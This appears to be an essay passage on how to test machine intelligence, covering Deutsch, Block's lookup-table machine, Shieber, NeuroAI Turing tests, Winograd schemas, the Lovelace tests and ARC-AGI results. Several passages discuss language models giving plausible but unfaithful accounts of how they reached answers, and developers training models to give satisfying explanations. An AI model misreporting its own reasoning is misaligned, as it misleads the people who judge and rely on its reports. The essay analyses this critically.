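In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He cared about the story because he takes thinking to be primarily a matter of choosing one's motivations, not turning a prompt into an output. Science works the same way. Scientists notice a problem, guess at explanations, then criticise and test them, rather than extracting theories from data. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* adds that for Deutsch real intelligence means creating knowledge, as opposed to repeating or remixing it. The machine's story is supposed to show that it had found the problem worth solving, which a solution alone would not show.

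A machine's account of how it made a discovery helps a judge only if it is true. Physicists' memoirs are full of such stories, and a language model could write one in the same style for a result it had reached by trying ten thousand variations because its developers told it to. A judge could check some of the story against the developers' records, which would show whether somebody had told the model to work on quantum gravity and which attempts it had written out and abandoned. The judge could then catch a false claim that the model had chosen the problem itself, without looking inside the network. The judge could learn much less from the records about why the model preferred one idea to another.

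Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. The test also works only once, because after the solution is published, the next model can learn it and how it was discovered.

Since that conversation, AI has improved quickly at physics problems that people choose for it. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of research problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a top physicist about a day. Leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results reported in September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the completed set. This is impressive evidence of ability, but by Deutsch's standard it is the less important half, because physicists picked the problems.

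On 25 November a Stanford physicist released a paper that claims to present a quantum theory of gravity and credits GPT-6 Astra in its acknowledgements. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replies that the paper does not come close to one. Its approach stalled in the 1980s, and in his view the paper sidesteps some of the big problems from that time and assumes away or ignores the rest. Even if the theory had been right, Altman's question would have been hard to answer, because a judge would have needed to know how much of the story came from the model and how much from the physicist.

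Mathematics shows more clearly how far a result can be separated from the account of how it was found. Oppenheim mentions that AI had by then proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof is the best justification there is, because every step follows from earlier ones by accepted rules. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can therefore confirm the result without knowing anything about the system that produced it.

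A proof need not show how anyone discovered the result. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. In the usual proof, we first check that the formula holds for n = 1. We then assume that the first n odd numbers add up to n² and add the next odd number, 2n + 1. The total is n² + 2n + 1, or (n + 1)², so the formula also holds for n + 1, and therefore for every positive whole number n. The proof is complete, but nobody could have discovered the formula this way, because we need the formula before we can start the proof. Someone might have found it by adding up a few cases and spotting the pattern, or by arranging pebbles in squares, and the proof would be the same.

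A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis already gives a reason to believe the result, so anyone who also requires an explanation must say what is missing. They may want an account of how the machine found the proof. The proof does not supply one, and if the machine is asked for its own account, it is hard to establish whether that account is true. Michie would have asked instead whether mathematicians who study the proof can then solve problems they could not solve before.

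### Explanations learned from text

A language model is trained on many explanations. Textbooks print worked solutions next to their answers, and teachers, doctors and chess players have written about how they reach their decisions. When an examiner asks a model to explain itself, its training data usually includes what people say in that situation. The model can therefore produce the expected explanation in the same way as the expected answer, and the explanation doesn't show how it reached the answer. Johnson-Laird and Ragni's question about Ann is especially open to this problem because their paper prints the question together with the answer they hope to get.

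The obvious remedy is to use new questions, and it works for justifications. If a machine gives good reasons for its answer to a problem that nobody has published, it cannot have copied them, and a judge can check each one. It doesn't matter that the machine learned to give reasons from people, since people learned to do so from each other. Similarly, Michie's criterion still works because a pupil who can suddenly classify new cases has learned something real, wherever the teacher got it.

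New questions are much less useful for testing a machine's account of how it reached an answer. A model that has never seen a particular sum has still read many descriptions of how people add, and it can apply the usual description to the new numbers. The description will fit the answer and sound right. The judge could vary the question and check whether the answers change as the explanation implies they should. Researchers have done this on a large scale, and their results give little reason to trust a model's account of its own process. The objection therefore weakens the requirement as most people would naturally apply it, by asking the machine how it got its answer and reading what it writes.

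### Right answers without explanations

The opposite objection is that a machine may reason correctly and be unable to say how. Michie's specialists cannot explain their reasoning either, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. It is therefore easier to defend explanation as one way to pass the test than as a requirement for everyone. Whether to require it depends on what the test is for. A hospital may reasonably refuse a brilliant diagnostic system that cannot explain its diagnoses, because it wants to catch the mistakes. The hospital is judging whether to rely on the system, which doesn't settle how intelligent the system is.

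In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) seem to prove this objection mathematically. They write in the abstract that an AI may answer some problems correctly without being able to give "a correct logical explanation for how it arrived at the answer". If that meant what it appears to mean, no explanation requirement could be fair to every correct reasoner.

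Their running example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to find the treatment times, x₁ and x₂, that minimise the total time x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where neither time can be negative. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is to use only the faster treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time gives the same total.

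This would be trivial if the question always stated the rates plainly, but Bastounis and colleagues also allow it to describe a number by giving a computer program that produces an approximation within 2⁻ⁿ of the number for any n one asks for. Such a program might print 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 and so on. One can never tell from this output whether the number is exactly 1/2 or differs from it at some later digit, and no method of reading the code works for every program. So one cannot always tell which treatment is faster, or whether they are equally fast.

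Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI reasons consistently if it answers a problem correctly however the question is worded. They prove that an AI which accepts every wording and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often. The paradox is that if one picks a single wording for each problem, some AI answers every question on the resulting list correctly. Their result about explanation is that a list of this kind contains a question that the AI answers correctly, but for which no AI can give a logically correct explanation.

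Bastounis and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a proof. A proof is a finite piece of text, so if one existed for this question, some program could store it and print it. If no AI can supply the proof, it must be because the accepted rules of proof do not yield one, and then a person following the same rules couldn't supply it either. The body of the paper describes the missing explanation as an argument for why the solution is correct, which makes it a justification. The abstract's phrase about how the AI arrived at the answer suggests an account of the process, which the theorem does not rule out. An AI that had stored the answer could truthfully say that it had looked it up, and this would be a faithful explanation even though nobody can prove the answer.

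The theorem also needs assumptions that no real examination satisfies, including that the AI must handle questions of any length. Bastounis and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long row of zeros ending in 1. They can write questions that a given always-answering AI is certain to fail, but their general method produces questions about as long as the AI's program, plus at most 3,300 characters if the language is MATLAB. For a language model, whose program includes all its weights, such a question would run to billions of characters. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that tests should reward models for admitting ignorance. It does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

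Bastounis and colleagues' remedy is more useful to someone designing a test than their impossibility result. They prove that, for the same problems, there is an AI that accepts any wording of a problem and a time limit, and within that limit either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". If a problem has a single solution, the AI will answer it when the limit is long enough.

An examiner could similarly allow a machine that gives the right answer to say it doesn't know how it got there. That would often be the honest reply, from a specialist as much as from a machine. If the examiner fails every candidate who says so, developers have a reason to train their models to say something more satisfying, and the easiest thing to train is the explanation people expect.

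## The view that the inner process must be examined

An examiner who doubts a machine's account of itself can look at how it works instead, as Johnson-Laird and Ragni do when they read a program's source code. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument for doing this even when the machine has answered every question well. In 1981 he described a machine that, in his view, had "the intelligence of a toaster" although it could hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour.

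### Aunt Bertha

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block begins by improving the view he wants to attack. Turing's test depends on unreliable judges. Simple programs fool some of them, and others might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that we can define a sensible reply. On the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes. A lucky run of answers would not show this capacity, and someone who was paralysed or chose to play dumb could still have it.

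Block then describes his machine. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, listing every conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write what one particular person would say, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine uses the list like this:

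1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. The two carry on in this way until the hour is up.

Turing's examiner would not catch Block's machine. His follow-up questions about a winter's day and Mr Pickwick were hard to prepare for, but the machine's programmers have prepared a reply to every possible follow-up. Its answers also fit together, because it chooses each one by matching the whole conversation so far, not just the last question.

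The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches strings of letters and copies out the next one. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Two systems could reply equally well to everything, yet only one might be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its replies. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

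Block denies that the same argument would make every computer program unintelligent just because people wrote it. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the intelligence it showed would be its own, much as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He compares his own machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is clever.

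In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist McDermott (2013) disputes the assumption that people must have thought up the replies in the table. Suppose psychologists write a program that models a person's thinking. It can receive only finitely many different series of messages in an hour, so another program could automatically work out its reply to each and store the replies in a table. Nobody would have thought of the replies, including any puns, in advance. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program and holds that we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original.

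This is a good objection to the claim that all the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. But Block says in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident. It is unintelligent because it does so little when it answers. On that view, a table made from an intelligent program is like the notes of a student who worked out every answer the night before, because the notes record the student's thinking but do none themselves. McDermott would reply that a person should be compared with the whole table, not with the small program that searches it. Whoever is right, nobody could settle the matter by talking to the two machines, since they would say the same things, and that much supports Block.

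### The size of the table

Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them also make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

A short conversation needs a smaller table. The median five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's experiment had eight messages, so the interrogator sent about four. If the machine always gives the same reply to the same series of messages, the table needs one entry for each series the interrogator could send. With N possible messages at each turn, the number of entries is

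N + N² + N³ + N⁴ ≈ N⁴.

McDermott's figure for N is much larger than Block's. He lets the interrogator send up to 500 characters, using mostly the 10,000 most common English words, and counts every possible ordering of the words.

| Messages the table must cover | Possible messages per turn (N) | Entries for four turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty-word sentences that make sense (Block) | 10¹⁵ | 10⁶⁰ |
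| All grammatical twenty-word sentences (Block) | 10³⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |
| Strings of common words, up to 500 characters (McDermott) | 10³⁶⁷ | 10¹⁴⁷⁰ |

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Even the smallest of these tables, with one entry on each atom, would need ten billion Earths.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing unintelligent could have that capacity, even in a universe with different physics. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers a definition of intelligence, but Turing did not offer one. An examiner assessing a real machine has no reason to distrust its pass because of a machine that nobody could build.

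### Shieber's interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends Turing's test while accepting that a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence. His defence draws on a slightly weaker kind of proof used in computer science, in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim with a known and tiny chance of error.

In Shieber's example, Peter claims that two huge diagrams of dots and lines have different patterns of connections, rather than the same pattern drawn in two ways. Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one diagram, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one it came from. If the patterns differ, he can work it out, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the copy could have come from either diagram and he can only guess. If they repeat the test k times, his chance of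 guessing right every time is 1/2ᵏ, less than one in a million for twenty rounds. Peter's repeated correct answers convince Victoria, although he has never shown her a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber treats conversation in a similar way. Let us say that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. A judge picks k of these series at random and passes the machine if it handles more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general capacity will pass is less than

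e^(−k/16).

With 100 series this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

The calculation rules out a machine that passes by luck, but Block's machine does not rely on luck, so Shieber considers how much it would have to store. A machine that has memorised replies to a fixed list of questions needs storage in proportion to the length of the list. Covering half of everything a judge might say takes far more, because each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible remarks. Shieber estimates that the universe could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, even with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics could allow, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. Reaching that figure takes log₂ 10²⁰⁰ doublings, a little under 670, so a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would require more storage than the universe could hold. People speak that many words in less than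 a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would exceed its capacity.

Shieber (2014) lowers the limit further in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. By his revised estimate, a machine as big as the universe could keep up a conversation for 36.6 seconds. This falls to about 27 seconds because signals from the far side of the machine would arrive too late to be of use. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could last 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words.

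Shieber's proof depends on how the judge behaves as well as on the physical limit on storage, although in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post about this work, he writes that he assumes nothing beyond "the brute laws of physics". The error rates depend on the judge picking remarks at random from everything anyone could say, and on the machine not knowing what is coming. Shieber warns that if a judge keeps to subjects the machine has prepared for, the transcript may look convincing but proves nothing. The small talk in Jones and Bergen's games is far more predictable than conversation in general, so Shieber's tiny error rates do not apply to GPT-4.5's pass.

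The machine must also work alone. Shieber shows why with a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other judge. This is the same trick as Jones's in chess.

Shieber's largest assumption is that a machine is intelligent if it can converse on any subject without an astronomically large memory. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have proved this assumption, and he allows that another argument against the test might succeed.

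Block's and Shieber's positions are closer than they seem. Dennett had already suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence should exclude machines whose methods need exponentially growing resources. Block replied that this grants his point, because it is a condition on how the machine works. Shieber also accepts such a condition, but argues that a judge can check it by asking questions, without examining the machine's inner workings.

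### What a smaller machine could be doing

A language model easily meets Shieber's condition. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights has far fewer weights than there are sensible twenty-word sentences, even on Block's lower estimate. It cannot store a separate reply to each sentence, so it must compute its replies to most new questions. This argument does not establish what kind of computation the model performs.

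Block also considered machines that would not need a giant table. One works out what your fingers would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so its memory need not grow as the conversation gets longer. Block suggests that when this machine types your philosophical remarks, it is computing the paths of particles rather than doing philosophy. Many people would disagree, since the simulation contains something corresponding to every event in your brain. Block seems to have had doubts too. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that a similar claim, about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, went too far. The memorising machine is therefore still the only clear-cut example of fluent conversation without intelligence, and Shieber has shown that nobody can build it.

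A real machine is more likely to use methods that are neither a giant table nor an exact copy of a person's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds numbers by working out a rough total and the last digit separately. Block would not count this method against the model merely because it is unusual. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and only later discover that their minds work on different principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to then decide that they are unintelligent.

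Block's argument rules out one kind of process without saying which kinds are acceptable. He thinks that intelligence requires "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more about it. His argument doesn't need more detail to refute a definition, since one counterexample is enough. It is much less useful to an examiner, who would know to fail a giant lookup table but not what to look for in any other system. Some researchers instead compare the machine with a brain, because brains are the one kind of system that everyone agrees is intelligent.

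### Turing++ Questions

*Turing++ Questions* (Poggio and Meyers, 2016) describes a test that the two and their colleagues were developing at the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines at MIT. The examiner shows a system a picture or a film and asks what is there, who is there, what the people are doing and what they will do next. In one example, a photograph of a street market, human viewers can see at once that three people are talking around a pushchair, and they don't confuse the trousers for sale with those the shoppers are wearing.

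Poggio and Meyers require more of a system than good answers. Its answers must resemble those that people give, its internal workings must match recordings from human and monkey brains, and its development must be like a person's. One reason for examining the internal workings, which Block also gave, is to make sure that a model isn't "just faking the output of a human brain" with a giant table of what people usually do.

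They thought that identifying faces was the question closest to being answerable at all these levels. Psychologists have measured how well people do it, and brain scans show which areas of the visual cortex are involved. Macaque monkeys have a similar network of areas, called face patches, where researchers can record from single neurons. Three of the patches respond in different ways:

- In the patch called ML, a neuron responds to a particular face seen from a particular angle.
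- In AL, a neuron that responds to one view tends to respond to its mirror image too, such as the left and right profiles.
- In AM, a neuron responds to a particular individual, and the angle matters much less.

A successful model would do well or badly on the same faces as people, have stages corresponding to the patches, and predict how the neurons respond to the same photographs. In 2016, Poggio and Meyers said that such models were beginning to appear. A system that recognised every face perfectly would do badly on this test, because people make mistakes. Poggio and Meyers accept this, and think their approach will probably not produce the most effective AI programs.

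The proposed test is unfinished. Poggio and Meyers want a model's performance to correlate strongly with human data, but do not say how strong the correlation must be. They also plan to test babies, but their account of face identification includes no developmental measure.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to differ from brains no more than brains differ from each other. It does not require a perfect match with any one brain, because no two brains respond in exactly the same way. The model must also behave like the person or animal it represents.

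To apply the test to, say, vision, researchers show the same images to several animals and to the model. Let Xᵢ be the recordings from animal i, let Xₘ be the model's activations, and let M be a measure of how far apart two sets of responses are. The researchers calculate two collections of distances:

- Δ(animals) contains M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals.
- Δ(model) contains M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for the model and each animal.

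The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two collections and its distances are not systematically larger on average. Researchers choose the measure M to suit their question, so a model can pass with one measure and fail with another.

A small study could make the statistical part far too easy to pass. With three animals and a measure that gives the same distance in both directions, each collection contains only three distances. A two-sided rank-sum test, one of those that Feather and colleagues suggest, then cannot produce a p-value below 0.1. At the usual 5% level it could never find a difference, however unlike a brain the model was, so only the comparison of averages could rule the model out. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that small or noisy datasets can make the test too lenient, and recommend collecting better data.

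They also gather results from earlier studies. A score of 90% here means the model predicts an animal's neural responses about 90% as well as another animal's responses do.

| Brain area or ability | How close the best models came |
| --- | --- |
| Object recognition in macaque inferior temporal cortex | About 90% |
| Human visual cortex, natural images | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
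| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, which is involved in navigation | Close to the level between animals |
| Macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below the level between animals |
| Hearing, language and physical understanding | Below the level between individuals |

No model matched a whole brain. The good results are mostly for vision, and the macaque data cover only about the first 200 milliseconds of the response, which is long enough to recognise an object but hardly long enough to think about it. Models fell short in areas including language, the ability that Turing's game tests. Feather and colleagues see the high vision scores mainly as a reason to find harder tests.

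Agreement between animals can itself be very low. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) applied the test to mice feeling objects with their whiskers. The average correlation between each mouse and the others pooled together was only 0.175, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model could match that figure and still have little measurable in common with any mouse.

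Scores also depend on how researchers line up two sets of responses. The neurons in two brains do not come in matching pairs, so researchers usually fit a formula that predicts one set of responses from the other. If the formula is too flexible, it can make different mechanisms look alike. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose using the strictest kind of formula that still predicts one animal's responses accurately from another's. They also apply it in both directions between model and brain, as one would between two animals.

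Thobani and colleagues found that several vision models scored much the same when used to predict human brain scans. The scores spread out when the researchers instead predicted the models from the brain scans, and the best were for networks whose units are arranged in space somewhat like neurons in the cortex. A likely reason is that a formula predicting the brain can leave out anything in the model that it doesn't need, whereas predicting the model reveals features that the brain lacks. Researchers have usually only predicted the brain from the model, so scores like 90% may overstate how closely the models resemble the brain.

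Even a perfect score would not fully answer Block's objection, because the test compares activations without checking whether they affect the answer. Block's programmers could store, next to each of Aunt Bertha's replies, the brain activity she would have had while giving it. The machine could then copy out those numbers as its activations, and they would match a brain's to any degree of precision. Such a table is even more impossible than the original, but a real network's activations might also resemble a brain's without affecting its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, which is one of the methods for interpreting a network.

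### Would the Martians pass?

Block's Martians would fail both of these tests. They might answer every question about the street market as we do, but their brains would not match ours. A machine that reasoned well by some new method would fail for the same reason, and one that was much better than people would also fail on behaviour. Feather and colleagues say that researchers don't generally consider models with superhuman performance brain-like, because anyone could tell them apart from people by their abilities. An intelligent machine could already lose Turing's game by behaving unlike a person, and under these tests it could also fail because its inner workings were unlike a person's.

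The charge of chauvinism towards Martians doesn't apply to Poggio and Meyers, because they aren't trying to measure intelligence in general. They think there are infinitely many kinds of intelligence and that engineers may build as many as they like, but that scientists need a better-defined question. They therefore choose human intelligence and use the word "intelligence" to mean only that. A model that fails their test is a poor theory of how people see, but it may still be an excellent machine.

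Feather and colleagues give much the same answer. Their test is for models of the brain, which they call a "natural reference point" that artificial systems may surpass. But they also write that, without such a standard, AI systems may remain "detached from any principled scientific notion of intelligence". Their argument does not support a claim this strong. Even if the brain is the only example of intelligence that everyone accepts, it does not follow that there is no other way to be intelligent.

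The stronger claim would be more plausible if all capable systems came to represent the world in the same way. There is some evidence of this in vision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that networks that classified photographs better had internal representations more similar to each other's and to those in human visual cortex. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which calls the NeuroAI Turing Test a clear statement of its field's goal, examines why successive layers of vision networks correspond to successive areas of the brain's visual system. If hard tasks had only one good solution, a machine that didn't match the brain would probably not have found it.

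*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether such findings show that all systems are converging on one best way to represent the world. Caution seems right, because people set the task and chose the categories for the networks in the photograph study. The networks' growing likeness to human vision shows that systems doing the same job can arrive at similar solutions, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine proving theorems or designing proteins.

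Feather and colleagues doubt that good behaviour guarantees a match. They argue that the best way to represent something depends on the constraints a system works under, and that biology's constraints are quite different from a computer's. They offer this as a reason to look inside a model as well as at its behaviour, and it is a good reason for models of the brain. But it also means that a machine could be just as intelligent while representing things differently because it runs on different hardware. An examiner who wants to know whether a language model is intelligent, rather than whether it is like us, would have to work out what the network does with a question and then decide whether that is closer to the Martians' thinking or to Aunt Bertha's table.

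## The view that abilities should be tested instead

Many AI researchers would rather test what a machine can do with unfamiliar problems than decide whether it thinks like a person, thinks in some other way or only looks up stored answers. They object to the imitation game because a machine can win it by hiding what it cannot do. The psychologist Gary Marcus gives an example in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. A computer scientist asked Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old from Odessa, how many legs a camel has. It replied "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject, and it later gave the same reply about an ant. A judge might forgive a foreign teenager for dodging questions, so the program's ignorance did little to hurt its chances of passing.

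Researchers who take this view think explanations are no better a test than imitation, because a machine can learn them from text. Solving an unpublished problem is harder to fake, and an examiner can mark the solution without trusting the machine's account of how it found it.

In January 2015 about fifty researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan a replacement for Turing's test. Marcus led the effort with the computer scientists Rossi and Veloso. In their editorial *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016), they argue that intelligence has too many dimensions for any single test, so they wanted a championship with many events. Proposals included school science exams, questions about films, and building a structure from a bag of parts. Murray Campbell of IBM, who had worked on the chess computer Deep Blue, favoured an automated series of tests with no human judges. He admitted that some decisions of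 advanced systems might be very hard to explain to people, but this is no objection if only abilities count.

### Winograd schemas

One event, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tested common sense by asking what a single pronoun in a sentence referred to. The AI pioneer Terry Winograd wrote the first example in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen without noticing that it could also refer to the demonstrators. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators.

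The grammar is the same in both versions, so it doesn't determine the answer. A program that always picks the first group mentioned will get one version right and the other wrong. Getting both right for the right reason requires knowledge that councils try to prevent violence and may refuse a permit to people who call for it. Requiring both answers also makes guessing less effective, since random guessing gets half the single questions right but only a quarter of the pairs.

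In 2016 four systems attempted sixty questions of this kind. The best got 58% right; the pass mark was 90%. Language models scored above 90% on a standard collection of schemas in 2019, after extra training on tens of thousands of similar problems.

Some schemas turned out to be easier than their designers intended. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can work out what "they" refers to just from the fact that "predators" occurs near "lions" more often than near "zebras". Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the challenge, conceded with colleagues in 2022 that AI had defeated it. They discussed it as a surrogate task, a stand-in for the ability researchers want to measure.

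### Experts and enquiries

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, proposed in 2003 to test a machine on specialist knowledge instead of common sense. One player is a member of a US national academy and the other is a computer. The judge, an academy member from the same field, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one would with a colleague, and then has to identify the computer. The contest takes place in three fields, and the computer passes if the judge in any one of them cannot do so reliably.

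Feigenbaum's judge is much harder to satisfy than an undergraduate making small talk. But his test keeps the imitation game's hidden players, so a computer could still lose by answering faster or knowing more than any academician. The evidence closest to a pass comes from tests where nobody had to mistake a model for a person, such as the AI proofs of 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's solutions to nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems. These results show that models can do work that academicians respect.

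The philosopher Nicola Damassino proposed the Questioning Turing Test in 2020, in which the machine asks the questions. It has to complete an enquiry, such as working out who somebody has in mind, in as few questions as possible while still sounding human. Dodging questions doesn't help the machine, because it has to find something out.

The examiner can measure a machine's strategy objectively by counting its questions. The answers to n yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. A machine looking for one person among 64 needs only six questions if each one halves the candidates, as "Is she alive?" might. If it guesses names one at a time, it needs about 32 on average.

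However, a machine can have a good strategy for one kind of enquiry without much general intelligence. For example, the web game Akinator has been guessing characters from players' answers since 2007, using what earlier players said about those characters. An examiner would have to keep changing the kind of enquiry so that a machine built for one kind had no advantage.

### Creation, with and without an explanation

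Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had no pretensions to originate anything. It could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in 2001. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output is no fluke of the hardware, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
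- Its designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output by appealing to its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

The third condition conflicts with a demand for explanation, because no machine could pass both the Lovelace test and a test that required a faithful account of how it produced the same output. If a machine writes a striking story and then gives a faithful, understandable account of how it did so, its designers can use that account to explain the story, and the machine fails the Lovelace test. The machine could still justify the story without failing, for instance by saying that the ending works because the first page prepares for it, since this would not tell the designers how it found the ending.

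The third condition is awkward to apply to a language model. Its designers can always say that the network multiplied its activations by its weights and picked a likely word. If this counts as an explanation, no language model can pass, but if the designers have to trace how the model arrived at a particular story, almost any output passes, however bad. A pass would also be temporary. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition met the third condition until researchers traced it, and the model was no less original afterwards. The test therefore measures the designers' knowledge at least as much as it measures the machine.

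Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the original Lovelace test was unbeatable, because anyone able to build a machine could explain its output given enough time. His Lovelace 2.0 test of 2014 drops the explanation requirement. A human judge picks a type of work and a set of constraints, and a referee confirms that an average person could meet them. In Riedl's example, the machine has to write a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge knows that a machine is writing and only has to be satisfied that the result is a story that meets the constraints.

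If the machine succeeds, the judge sets a harder task. The machine's score is the number of tasks it completes before failing, averaged across judges, so completing 4, 7 and 10 tasks for three judges would give a score of 7. The test does not require stories to be good, and current chatbots can write Riedl's in seconds. But a judge can keep adding constraints until no story in the training data comes close to meeting them all.

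### Chollet's measure of learning

The language models that beat the Winograd schemas had practised on tens of thousands of them. For François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, this kind of preparation spoils skill as a measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

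intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is low if the simplest method that works on the practice examples also works on the test, and high if the system has to go well beyond those examples. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system's score is a hundredth of the other's.

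Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. He therefore built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the first grid in every pair might contain empty outlines, and the second the same outlines filled in. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles limit prior knowledge by assuming only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and they limit experience by giving only a few examples.

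ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, also holds a contest for programs that must work offline on limited hardware. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on the contest's hidden puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

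ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that on harder levels. When the test came out in March, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores of 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three tests.

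The last figure depends on the software through which the model plays. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the system also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
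| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

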